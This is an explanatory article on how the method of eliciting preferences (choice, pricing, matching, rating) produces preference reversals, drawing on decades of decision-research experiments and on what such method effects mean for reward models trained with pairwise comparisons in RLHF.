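# How the method of asking changes measured human preferences, and what this does to reward models

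## What preference elicitation is, and why reward models depend on it

Preference elicitation means finding out what people prefer by asking them. Economists do it to put a money value on cleaner air or a protected wetland. AI developers do it to learn which of a chatbot's answers people like better, so they can train it to give more answers like those. Whoever asks has to choose a question and a form of reply, and people who face the same options under two different methods often give answers that imply different preferences.

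Suppose a rater (a person who judges AI outputs) gives answer A 4 points out of 7 and answer B 5 when she reads each by itself, but picks A when she later sees them side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports a similar reversal in judgements of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One instruction asked what Age of Empires (a series of video games) is and supplied a passage about it. Answer B summarized the passage, while answer A copied it almost word for word. Both broke off in mid-sentence. When the answers were rated separately, B got scores of 4, 6 and 5 from three raters, while A got 2, 6 and 4. The rater who gave A a 2 objected that it simply copied the input. Three other people saw the answers together, and all chose A because it had more information.

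Different people did the scoring and the comparing here, so the example doesn't show anyone changing their mind, and three raters per group is very few. But if the pattern held across thousands of such answers, a system trained on the scores would drift towards condensing, and one trained on the comparisons would drift towards copying. A developer who had collected only one kind of judgement would have no way of noticing this.

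### One gamble, four questions

An elicitation procedure is a way of asking for a preference. It includes the question, what the person sees, and the form of the answer. Psychologists and economists have mostly studied these procedures with simple gambles, because a gamble has few features and all of them are numbers. One example, from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published 1988), is a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500.

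In a choice task, a person picks one of two options, such as this ticket or another with 4 chances in 10 of winning $750. She does not have to say how much better her choice is.

In pricing, she names the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. Some experimenters instead ask for the most she would pay to play. Her answer is the ticket's certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble.

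In matching, she fills in a missing value so that two options are equally good to her. For example, the experimenter might ask what chance of winning $750 would be just as good as the ticket. Her answer is a probability equivalent. The experimenter could instead leave out one of the prizes. Pricing is a form of matching in which the missing value is a guaranteed sum of money, and both are called valuation tasks.

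A rating is a score on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 7 for how attractive the ticket is. Like a price, it assigns a number to a single option, but that number has no unit. The person decides what a 5 means, and she can give one without comparing the ticket with anything else in particular.

Each of these procedures gives an order of preference. Suppose the person's matching answer is 30%, meaning that she values a 30% chance of $750 exactly as much as the ticket. (Someone who cared only about average winnings would answer one third, because a tenth of $2,500 and a third of $750 are both $250.) She should then choose a 40% chance of $750 over the ticket, since it is better than the 30% chance she called equal to the ticket. If she chooses the ticket instead, the two procedures have produced different orders.

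Procedure invariance is the assumption that logically equivalent elicitation procedures reveal the same preference order. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review article by Slovic, states the condition for choice and pricing. A person prefers a gamble to a sum of money X if and only if her price for the gamble is higher than X, and she is indifferent between them if and only if her price equals X. The article pairs this with description invariance, the assumption that preferences do not depend on how the options are worded. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate is the same as one with a 10% mortality rate, so people's preferences should not depend on which phrase the doctor uses. A method effect is a systematic difference in answers that comes from the elicitation procedure rather than the options.

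Choice and matching often disagree about which option a person prefers, as Slovic points out, though it is natural to assume they would agree if one thinks of preferences as measurable in the way weight is. We can find the heavier of two stones by putting them in the two pans of a balance, which resembles choice, or by weighing each on a sliding scale and comparing the readings, which resembles matching. We expect both methods to pick the same stone, and if they didn't, we would conclude that one of the instruments was faulty. When choice and matching disagree about a preference, it is much less clear which method is at fault.

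### Why utility theory needs invariance

Utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, represents a person's preferences by giving each option x a number u(x), its utility, so that she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). In textbook presentations, such numbers can exist only if her preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z.

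Neither completeness nor transitivity specifies how to measure a person's preferences. Suppose she chooses x over y but puts a higher price on y. Her choice requires u(x) > u(y) and her prices require u(y) > u(x), so no single utility function can represent both. We could use one utility function for choosing and another for pricing, and the preferences each represents might be complete and transitive. But her answers would then no longer give a single preference order, and a theory meant to predict what she does in shops, auctions and opinion polls from one set of preferences would also need information about how each of them will ask the question.

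Experimenters have repeatedly found preference reversals, in which people choose one option but give the other a higher value. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced most of these reversals to a failure of procedure invariance. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that people ordered the same gambles differently when they rated their attractiveness than when they gave buying prices. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that preference reversals, taken at face value, suggest that people are not optimising anything even in the simplest choices.

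Slovic resists treating choice as the authoritative measure of preference, even though people in ordinary life choose things far more often than they fill in missing probabilities. Researchers say that a person "overprices" a gamble when she states a price for it but would rather have that much money than the gamble. The term describes only the direction of the gap between her price and her choice. It doesn't imply that her choice is the true preference and that all the bias is in her price.

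### From a judgement to a score

Developers meet the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developer then collects human judgements and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. Finally, the language model produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can also use the scores more simply, by sampling many answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. Bansal and colleagues did this with 64 answers at a time.

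RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, and says it is used mainly for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers have no answer key for checking raters' judgments of these qualities.

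The usual judgement is a pairwise comparison. A rater sees a prompt and two outputs and says which output is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. What remains is to get from "A is better than B" to a number for A and a number for B, and for this developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

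$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1 point more than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 points gives about 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, and a score of, say, 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

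Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developer computes the probability of the rater's actual choice under the current scores, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the average error. The error is about 0.31 when the chosen output leads by 1 point and about 1.31 when it trails by 1 point, and the second case has a larger effect on the adjustment. If many raters compared the same two outputs and three quarters chose A, the error would be smallest with A ahead by about 1.1 points, the gap at which the formula gives 75%.

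One can also train a reward model on ratings. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the 1-to-7 scores to run from 0 to 1 and trained a model to predict them directly, without the Bradley-Terry formula. Either kind of training produces a model that gives each output a single number, and you can't tell from that number which question the raters answered. For the two answers about Age of Empires, training on the ratings pushes B's score above A's, while training on the comparisons does the opposite.

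### What the formula takes for granted

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means treating each judgement as a noisy reading of a real difference in score. Under the model, raters sometimes prefer the lower-scoring option, but they do so at random, and less often as the gap widens. The scores must also be consistent across pairs. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1 point, so A scores about 2 points above C. The formula then implies that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whether or not anyone has asked them to compare the two.

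The formula has no term for how the question is asked. The probability depends only on r(A) and r(B), so if the page layout or the wording of the question changes raters' verdicts, the fitting procedure attributes the change to the scores. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, argues that RLHF in practice requires stronger assumptions than the formula does. Developers treat scores recovered from different raters, framings and contexts as interchangeable, and so usually collect a single judgement per pair. This assumption includes procedure invariance but is broader, because it also covers differences between people.

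A developer who trusts pairwise comparisons is assuming procedure invariance, even if he never collects results from a second procedure that could conflict with them. He assumes that the answer people prefer side by side is also the one they want when they see it alone. This matters because the people who use the chatbot mostly read one answer at a time. Their situation is closer to that of the rater who saw A by itself and thought it a lazy copy than to that of the rater who saw it next to something shorter.

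*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which the assumption is still a reasonable approximation: raters share an understanding of what they are judging, they have stable views about it, and the interface does not distort those views. Many tasks probably meet these conditions, especially those in which one output is clearly better. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two answers to a question about Manchester United's all-time leading goal scorer named Wayne Rooney and a "Sir Ralph Chapman". Raters gave the Rooney answer 7 and the Chapman answer 1, and everyone who compared the two chose Rooney. The method of asking can matter when the outputs are close in quality, or when each is better in a different way. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will then disagree with one who takes it to mean comforting,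 even if each rater's own judgments are consistent.

### Three readings of an inconsistency

When two procedures give different orders, there are at least three things that may have happened, and they call for different remedies.

People may form a preference only when they are asked about it. Slovic holds that for complex and unfamiliar options they seldom have a finished ranking, and construct an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, the Age of Empires raters had no settled opinion on how much detail a summary should have. Reading A alone drew their attention to the copying, reading it next to B drew their attention to the detail, and there is no further fact about which answer they really preferred. Collecting more judgements would then measure the response to one question very precisely, but would not reveal a preference that holds across questions.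 A developer would have to decide which question the raters should answer.

Alternatively, people may have preferences before they are asked, which the methods then measure with bias. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and also rate them. The more important attribute affected choices more than ratings, but the underlying values could be the same in both tasks if people's weights or strategies changed with the task. If this is right, a developer who knows how a method biases answers can in principle correct them, though the correction is only as accurate as the model of the bias.

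The third possibility is that preferences are stable but the answers vary randomly around them, which is called response noise. The scores for A (2, 6 and 4) and for B (4, 6 and 5) overlap so much that another three raters might well have put A ahead. Noise is the only kind of inconsistency the Bradley-Terry model allows for, and the remedy is to collect more judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but genuine preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also warn that random-looking answers can come from people who have no preference and answer only because the form requires it, and a table of labels does not show which kind of rater gave an answer.

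A single reversal is consistent with any of these explanations, so distinguishing them requires asking the same people more than once. If the cause is pure noise, people should contradict themselves about as often when the same question is repeated as when its form changes. A biased method should shift most people's answers in the same direction, by an amount that carries over to new options. Construction is harder to identify because it can also produce systematic shifts, but if preferences are constructed, a correction developed for one wording or layout should tend to fail under another.

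## Why people choose one option and put a higher price on the other

Slovic and Lichtenstein predicted preference reversals before anyone had observed one. In an experiment they reported in 1968, people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts to be won. The two psychologists reasoned that if one bet offered a likely modest prize and the other an unlikely large one, people would tend to choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

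Kim and Hoffman describe one such pair of bets, which experimenters have used for decades. The likely bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. The likely bet pays $3.86 on average and the long shot $3.85, so someone who cared only about average winnings would hardly mind which one she got.

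In the standard experiment, a participant sees several pairs of bets and picks the bet she would rather play from each pair. She also sees each bet by itself and states the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then checks whether she put the higher price on the bet she chose. If she chose the likely bet but put the higher price on the long shot, she has made a standard reversal. Choosing the long shot and pricing the likely bet higher is a non-standard reversal.

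Economists want participants to have a reason to answer honestly. This is easy with choices, because the participant can play the bet she picked. For prices, experimenters often use a procedure devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names her price, and the experimenter draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise she plays it. If the bet is worth $3 to her, her best answer is $3. If she said $5 and the offer were $4, she would be left with a bet she values less than the $4 she could have had. If she said $2 and the offer were $2.50, she would have to sell the bet for less than it is worth to her.

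### The experiments of 1971

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three versions, whose results Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, tabulates as shares of all decisions:

| Version | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary payoffs, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary payoffs, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

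The version with selling prices and imaginary payoffs had 173 participants, and the one with real payoffs had only 14. Those 14 won or lost points, which the experimenters converted at the end into payments from 80 cents to $8. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The difference in frequency between the two kinds of reversal matters more than the total number. People who are careless, or nearly indifferent between the bets, will sometimes contradict themselves, but such simple noise should produce contradictions in both directions. With selling prices, standard reversals were about 14 times as common as non-standard ones when the payoffs were imaginary, and about 7 times as common when they were real. Braga argues that this asymmetry, rather than inconsistency itself, challenges the economic theory of rational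 choice.

The asymmetry was much weaker with buying prices than with selling prices. People generally ask more for a gamble they own than they would pay to get it. *Who's biased?* (Yechiam, Ashby and Pachur, 2016), a meta-analysis of 35 articles, found an average gap of 0.58 standard deviations. An owner can inflate her price more when the prize is $16 than when it is $4, which may be why selling prices produced more standard reversals. But standard reversals were still twice as common as non-standard ones when people stated buying prices, so sellers' reluctance to part with a bet can't fully explain the asymmetry.

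### What Grether and Plott tried to rule out

Grether and Plott described their 1979 experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that participants in the psychologists' experiments had too little reason to think about their answers. Most of the earlier bets were imaginary, and even participants in the real-payoff version didn't learn what a point was worth until the end. Those participants also played or sold every bet, so their wealth changed as they went along, which might have changed their appetite for risk.

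Grether and Plott used the same pairs of bets and divided their participants into two groups. The first group, of 44, received a fixed $7 whatever they answered. The second, of 46, played for real money, but only one decision counted. The experimenters selected that decision at random after all the answers were in, so nobody's wealth could change while they were still answering. The prizes ran up to $40, though no bet was worth more than $3.86 on average.

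Real money didn't make reversals go away. In the fixed-payment group, people who had chosen the likely bet gave the long shot a higher price 56% of the time, while people who had chosen the long shot gave the likely bet a higher price only 11% of the time. With real money, the figures were 70% and 13%. Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon was "even stronger" with incentives, which overstates it a little. Choosing the likely bet but pricing the long shot higher was about equally common in both groups (71 times with fixed payment and 69 with real money), at roughly a quarter of all decisions. The percentage was higher with real money because those participants chose the likely bet less often (99 times, against 127).

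Another possible explanation was that the word "sell" made people bargain. Sellers in a market learn to ask for more than they would accept, and participants might have done the same out of habit, even though the offers were random and bargaining gained them nothing. In another experiment, Grether and Plott instead asked for the exact amount of money that would leave the person indifferent between the money and the bet. Reversals were about as frequent as before.

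Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) multiplied the stated prizes by 100 and had 84 participants compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs. Of those who chose the likely bet, 45% then priced the long shot higher, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's data. Letting participants play out a decision and repeat all the tasks lowered the rate slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Reilly (1982) put $4 in cash on each participant's desk at the start, because people in an earlier experiment had told him that the gains and losses didn't feel real. He also told some participants the average payoff of each bet, which reduced reversals significantly but left them common. Care and information seem to help somewhat, but in all these experiments reversals remained too frequent to be occasional slips.

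A more technical objection was that the argument that honesty is the best strategy under the random-offer procedure relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, a person's preference between two gambles should not depend on the parts they share. A participant who violates the axiom might state a price that differs from her certainty equivalent, and her reversal would then not be evidence against procedure invariance.

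Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) used a payment scheme without random offers in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*. They told 24 students that the experimenters would draw two gambles from each single-gamble task, and that each student would play the one she had rated or priced higher. Only the order of her answers mattered, so she had a reason to order the gambles the same way in every task. The orders still differed between tasks. A critic could still invoke the axiom because the experiment used random draws, but could no longer base the objection on how people turn offers into prices.

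### Intransitive choices or inconsistent prices

Suppose a participant prices the long shot at $5 and the likely bet at $3, then chooses the likely bet. If her prices are accurate, she values the long shot as much as $5 and the likely bet as much as $3. Since she prefers $5 to $3, by transitivity she should prefer the long shot. The two main possibilities are that her preferences are circular or that at least one of her prices doesn't match how she would choose between that bet and cash.

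In their 1990 paper, Tversky and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by adding a sure sum of money to each pair. Take $4, which lies between the two prices in the example. The participant chooses between the long shot and $4, and also between the likely bet and $4. Given that she has already made a standard reversal, her two answers show where it came from:

| Long shot or $4? | Likely bet or $4? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
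|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Choices are intransitive | 10.0% |
| $4 | $4 | Long shot overpriced | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Likely bet | Likely bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| $4 | Likely bet | Both prices inconsistent | 18.4% |

In the top row, her prices agree with her choices between bets and cash. But she prefers the long shot to $4, $4 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot, so her preferences form a cycle. In the second row, she prices the long shot at $5 but would rather have $4 than play it.

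Only a tenth of the reversals came from intransitive choices, while about 84% involved an overpriced long shot. This weakened theories that tried to explain reversals by giving up only transitivity. The method can classify a reversal only when the cash amount falls between the two prices, so these percentages exclude reversals in which the prices were very close together, or were both above or both below that amount. "Overpriced" here means only that people priced the long shot higher than their choices implied.

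### How the weight of an attribute depends on the task

*A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, 1992) divides the making of an answer into three steps, which makes it easier to compare explanations of why long shots get high prices. First, a person turns each number on the ticket into a subjective value, such as how likely 29% feels to her or how good $17.50 would be. She then combines these values into an overall impression of the gamble. Finally, she converts that impression into the reply the experimenter wants, such as a price or a rating. The explanations disagree about which step changes with the question.

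According to contingent weighting, the theory that Tversky and colleagues proposed in 1988, the importance of each attribute changes. For an option with attributes x and y, we can write its value in task t as

$$V_t(x, y) = \alpha_t\,u(x) + \beta_t\,v(y)$$

where u and v are the subjective values of the attributes, and α and β are their weights. The subscript t on the weights is the departure from standard theory, in which a person would have one α and one β for every task. If x is the more important attribute, the prominence effect means that its relative weight is larger in choice than in matching:

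$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{choice}}}{\beta_{\text{choice}}} > \frac{\alpha_{\text{matching}}}{\beta_{\text{matching}}}$$

One of the 1988 problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One program would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them picked the program that saved more lives. In the matching version, one number was missing, and people filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Someone who answered $40 million for the program that saved more lives, for example, should reject it at $55 million. Only about 4% of matching answers implied a preference for that program.

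The larger program saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 per life. An official would infer from the choices that most people think a life is worth at least that much, and from the matching answers that almost nobody does. One explanation for the prominence effect is that people look for a reason they could defend when choosing, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Matching requires them to make an exact trade between lives and dollars, so the cost is harder to ignore.

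For simple gambles, we can use a version of the theory that values a chance p of winning an amount A at p^α × A^β. The logarithm of this value is a weighted sum like the one above. Consider a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, both worth $9 on average, and keep β at 1. If α is 1.2 when a person chooses between them, the likely bet has a value of 8.8 and the long shot 5.7, so she chooses the likely bet. If α is 0.8 when she prices them, the values are 9.2 and 14.3, so she puts a higher price on the long shot. The long shot's value more than doubles, while the likely bet's value barely changes because raising 0.9 to a slightly different power makes little difference.

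The weights in this example are invented. If we could pick new ones for every result, the theory would predict nothing, so it needs a rule for determining in advance which weight will go up in which task. The prominence effect is one such rule. Another is scale compatibility, the principle that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize should count for more in pricing than in choice. Similarly, asking for the answer as a probability should favor the likely bet.

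Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that a person naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the chance of not winning, but usually stops too early because turning a probability into dollars takes effort. She needs to make only a small adjustment for a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, but a large one for an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. This predicts that people will overprice long shots badly and likely bets only slightly, which resembles the pattern in the 1990 data.

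That pattern isn't enough to confirm scale compatibility, though, because the comparisons with cash were also choices. If people give more weight to probability whenever they choose, they will take a sure $4 over the long shot, and the long shot will look overpriced even if pricing it introduced no bias.

A better test changes the units of the answer and doesn't involve choice. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, gave 77 Stanford students two facts about each of twelve large companies: its market value in 1986, in billions of dollars, and its rank by profit in 1987. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. Only the units differed, so both groups should have put the companies in the same order. But the 1986 market value had a relative weight of 0.64 in the dollar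 predictions and 0.32 in the rank predictions. When one company in a pair had the higher 1986 market value and the other had the better profit rank, students predicting dollars favored the one with the higher market value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks.

A second study found a smaller effect. In it, 258 people predicted students' results in a history course from a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another. The weight of the letter grade was 0.51 when people predicted a grade and 0.40 when they predicted a rank.

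Slovic and colleagues then tested whether the effect depended on adjusting from a starting number. They asked 78 students to choose which of two people would do better in history, without giving a number. Half chose who would get the higher grade, and half chose who would get the higher rank. The student with the better letter grade was chosen 56% of the time in one group and 49% in the other. The difference is real but small, so adjusting from a number is probably not the only cause of compatibility effects, though it may well account for most of their size when people have to produce a figure.

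*Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* used eye tracking to study what people attend to while they answer. Participants chose the likely bet both times for 66% of the pairs, and bid more for the long shot in 61% of them. Their attention to the bets' attributes also changed between choosing and bidding. They took about 4.3 seconds to choose and 6.9 seconds to bid, and bids on long shots took a second longer than bids on likely bets. We would expect the extra second if people had further to adjust for long shots, but it would also fit almost any theory in which long shots are harder to price.

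### Changing the rule instead of the weights

Goldstein and Einhorn (1987) argued that the preference changes in the last step, when a person converts her impression into a reply. In their expression theory, she judges how good a gamble is relative to its own best and worst outcomes, then finds the corresponding point on the answer scale. If that point is 30% of the way up, she prices a gamble that pays nothing or $10 at $3, and one that pays nothing or $50 at $15. On a rating scale from 0 to 80, she would give both a 24. Prices can therefore favor long shots even if her impression of each gamble is the same when she prices it as when she rates it.

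Change-of-process theory instead puts the change in the middle step, where people combine chances and prizes. It takes the subjective value of each to be the same in every task. For a probability p of winning x and otherwise nothing, the theory describes ratings of attractiveness and buying prices by

$$\text{rating} = J_A\left[k\,s(p) + u(x)\right] \qquad \text{price} = J_B\left[s(p)\,u(x)\right]$$

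where s(p) and u(x) are the subjective values of the probability and the prize, k puts them on a common scale, and each J is a function that turns higher impressions into higher answers. So a person adds the chance and the prize when she rates, and multiplies them when she prices.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose s(p) = p, u(x) = x in dollars, and k = 80. By addition, a 94% chance of $3 gets 75.2 + 3 = 78.2 and a 9% chance of $56.70 gets 7.2 + 56.7 = 63.9, so she rates the likely gamble higher. By multiplication, the values are 2.8 and 5.1, so she puts the higher price on the long shot. Her order reverses even though how good $56.70 seems to her and how likely 9% feels stay the same.

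Mellers and colleagues tested this on 36 gambles, combining six probabilities with six prizes. Two groups of about 40 Berkeley undergraduates each rated the gambles from 0 to 80, and two other groups of the same size stated the most they would pay to play them. If people add probability and prize, a larger prize should raise the rating by the same amount at every probability, so plotting a curve for each probability should give parallel curves. If they multiply the two, a larger prize should matter more when the chance of winning is high, and the curves should spread apart. The average ratings formed nearly parallel curves, and a multiplicative rule could account for the prices. Individual graphs showed that the vast majority of participants considered both probability and prize, so averaging people who looked only at the chances with people who looked only at the prizes is unlikely to explain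 the parallel curves.

The case against contingent weighting is less obvious, because the 1988 paper also contains a more general model. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so for gambles with only gains, change-of-process theory is a special case of that model. The general model lets scales and rules change with the task but doesn't predict when they will. The narrower version, in which only the weights change, makes definite predictions, but Mellers and colleagues found that their data fit neither it nor expression theory.

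Another of their experiments also included gambles with prizes of zero and gambles with losses. The order of the attractiveness ratings for the original gambles then changed in a way that suggested more people were multiplying. A person who adds would find a 94% chance of winning nothing more attractive than a 5% chance of winning nothing, which is absurd, and seeing such a gamble may have alerted people to the problem. Change-of-process theory allows for such a switch. If people had kept the same rule and changed only its weights, it would be harder to explain why including a few other gambles changed how they ordered the original ones.

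However, these experiments compared ratings with buying prices and didn't include choices, so they don't show whether the prominence effect explains, for example, the answers about road safety. The paper by Mellers, Chang and colleagues came closer to choice by having 48 students pick one gamble from a pair and say how strongly they preferred it, as well as rate and price gambles one at a time. The same subjective values could still describe all the tasks. But although the theory was designed to avoid changing weights, it had to assume that when people compared two gambles, an attribute got more weight the more the gambles differed on it. I would therefore treat the theories as partial explanations of different tasks, rather than expect one of them to cover every reversal.

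### Attitudes to risk that appear in prices but not in choices

Reversals can also change what researchers conclude about people's taste for risk. In the well-known fourfold pattern, people seek risk when they face unlikely gains or likely losses, and avoid it when they face likely gains or unlikely losses. This is why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, explains the pattern partly by assuming that people overweight small probabilities.

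Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, found the fourfold pattern when they asked people to price gambles, but not when they asked them to choose between each gamble and a sure amount equal to its average payoff. Someone might price a 10% chance of $20 at $3, which looks like a taste for risk because the gamble is worth $2 on average, and then choose a sure $2 over the gamble. This closely resembles the overpriced long shot in the reversal experiments. It suggests that at least part of the fourfold pattern comes from asking people to name a price, and that an economist who had only prices could mistake it for a general feature of how people take risks.

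Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) found systematic violations of procedure invariance in a meta-analysis of 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. The average estimates agreed with the theory's standard claims about how people respond to outcomes and probabilities. Much of the variation between studies remained unexplained, so knowing the elicitation procedure would not be enough to predict a new study's results.

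### Delayed payments and difficult comparisons

Preference reversals also occur when nothing is left to chance, so the way people handle probabilities can't be their only cause. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024) tested choices and bids for a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. People chose the smaller, sooner payment 74% of the time but bid more for it only 31% of the time. When the payments were losses, people chose the smaller, sooner one 25% of the time but bid as if it were the less bad option 62% of the time. Scale compatibility can explain both results. People focused more on the amount of money when bidding, which favors the larger gain and the smaller loss.

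*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes reversals to the difficulty of comparing an option with a sum of money. The study reproduced the usual reversals with gambles, found similar ones with delayed payments, and eliminated both by making the options easier to compare with the prices. Another study reports in its title that *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. The results needn't conflict, because helping people compare bets with each other is different from helping them compare a bet with money. If both hold up, a person who prices a bet alone goes wrong because she has trouble working out what it is worth in dollars, not because she has forgotten the alternative.

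This would also help explain why reversals are less frequent when people never have to state a price. *Trust me; I know what I am doing* notes that earlier studies consistently found lower reversal rates when experimenters worked out a valuation from a series of choices between the bet and sure amounts. Because that valuation is itself based on choices, we would expect it to agree better with people's choices between bets, whatever causes reversals.

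Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023), in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference Reversals*, found substantial evidence that people reverse their preferences less often when they correctly remember which bet they chose. People may be adjusting their prices to fit the choice they remember. If so, a low reversal rate in a short experiment could reflect a wish to look consistent more than a settled preference.

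## Which quantity is held fixed and which is adjusted

The preference-reversal experiments described so far mostly asked people to state values in money. But a comparison between a gamble and a sure sum involves three quantities (the prize, the chance of winning it, and the sure sum), and an experimenter can fix any two and ask for the third. If the experimenter offers a 60% chance of $30 and asks what sure sum is just as good, the answer is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The experimenter can also fix the sure sum at $20 and ask what chance of $30 is just as good, which gives the probability equivalent of $20.

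Someone who maximizes expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. We can set her utility for nothing at 0 and for $30 at 1, since the choice of scale doesn't affect her preferences. Her certainty equivalent c and her probability equivalent p must then satisfy

$$u(c) = 0.6 \qquad\qquad p = u(20)$$

If she cares only about average winnings, she answers $18 and 67%. If her utility grows with the square root of money, she dislikes risk and answers $10.80 and 82%. In both cases, her two answers depend on the same utility curve, so we can use one to check the other. If she says a 60% chance of $30 is worth $10.80 to her, she should answer 60% when asked what chance of $30 is as good as $10.80.

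Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this check in four experiments. They asked people for one kind of equivalent and later asked the same people a linked question about the other kind. They used both orders and tested gains and losses separately. The check doesn't depend on expected utility theory. Suppose a person treats a 60% chance as if it were 50%. This lowers her certainty equivalent, but it affects the second question in the same way, so her answer should still be 60%.

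People's probability equivalents implied systematically higher utilities for the sure sums than their certainty equivalents did. In an invented example, someone says that a 60% chance of $30 is worth $12, but later asks for a 70% chance of $30 in exchange for $12. The utility of $12 is 0.6 by her first answer and 0.7 by her second. An adviser who relied on the second answer would think her more averse to risk than one who relied on the first, and would steer her towards safer investments.

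Measured preferences can vary even within one method. According to *Lottery Equivalents*, a methodological note, the conventional methods produce different utility curves depending on which probabilities the experimenter uses. They also build later questions on earlier answers, so an early bias can grow. The note links this dependence on probabilities to the special appeal of certainty and proposes comparing gambles with other gambles rather than with sure outcomes.

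### From money to probability, and from money to delay

If the units of the answer affect how much people value a bet, changing the units might also change which of two bets they value more. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang tested this in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* with three likely bets and three long shots. The likely bets ranged from a 98% chance of $4.50 to a 90% chance of $5, and the long shots from a 23% chance of $19.50 to a 19% chance of $23.50. All six paid between $4.41 and $4.50 on average. The 151 participants chose between likely bets and long shots and also valued each bet by itself. A random draw determined whether a participant stated these values as sure sums or as chances of winning $24.

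A parallel experiment with 152 participants replaced risk with delay. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had already found that many people choose $1,600 in a year and a half over $3,550 in ten years, yet put a higher present value on the later payment. Shubatt and Yang used smaller amounts, from $8.25 in 30 days to $27 in 750 days. Some participants stated how much money today would be as good as each payment. Others stated a time equivalent, the delay at which $27.50 would be as good as the payment. A shorter time equivalent means a participant valued the payment more, because $27.50 is worth more the sooner it comes.

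In both experiments, most people chose the likely bet or the sooner payment. The table gives the valuations for the nine pairings in each experiment, adjusted because participants also saw every option with its payoff multiplied by 1.6.

| Form of the answer | Option with the higher median value | Gap between the medians |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | Long shot in all nine pairings | $0.88 to $1.50 |
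| Chance of $24 | Likely bet in all nine | 27 to 32 percentage points |
| Money today | Later payment in seven of nine | $0.13 to $1.88 in those seven |
| Delay of $27.50 | Sooner payment in all nine | 443 to 574 days |

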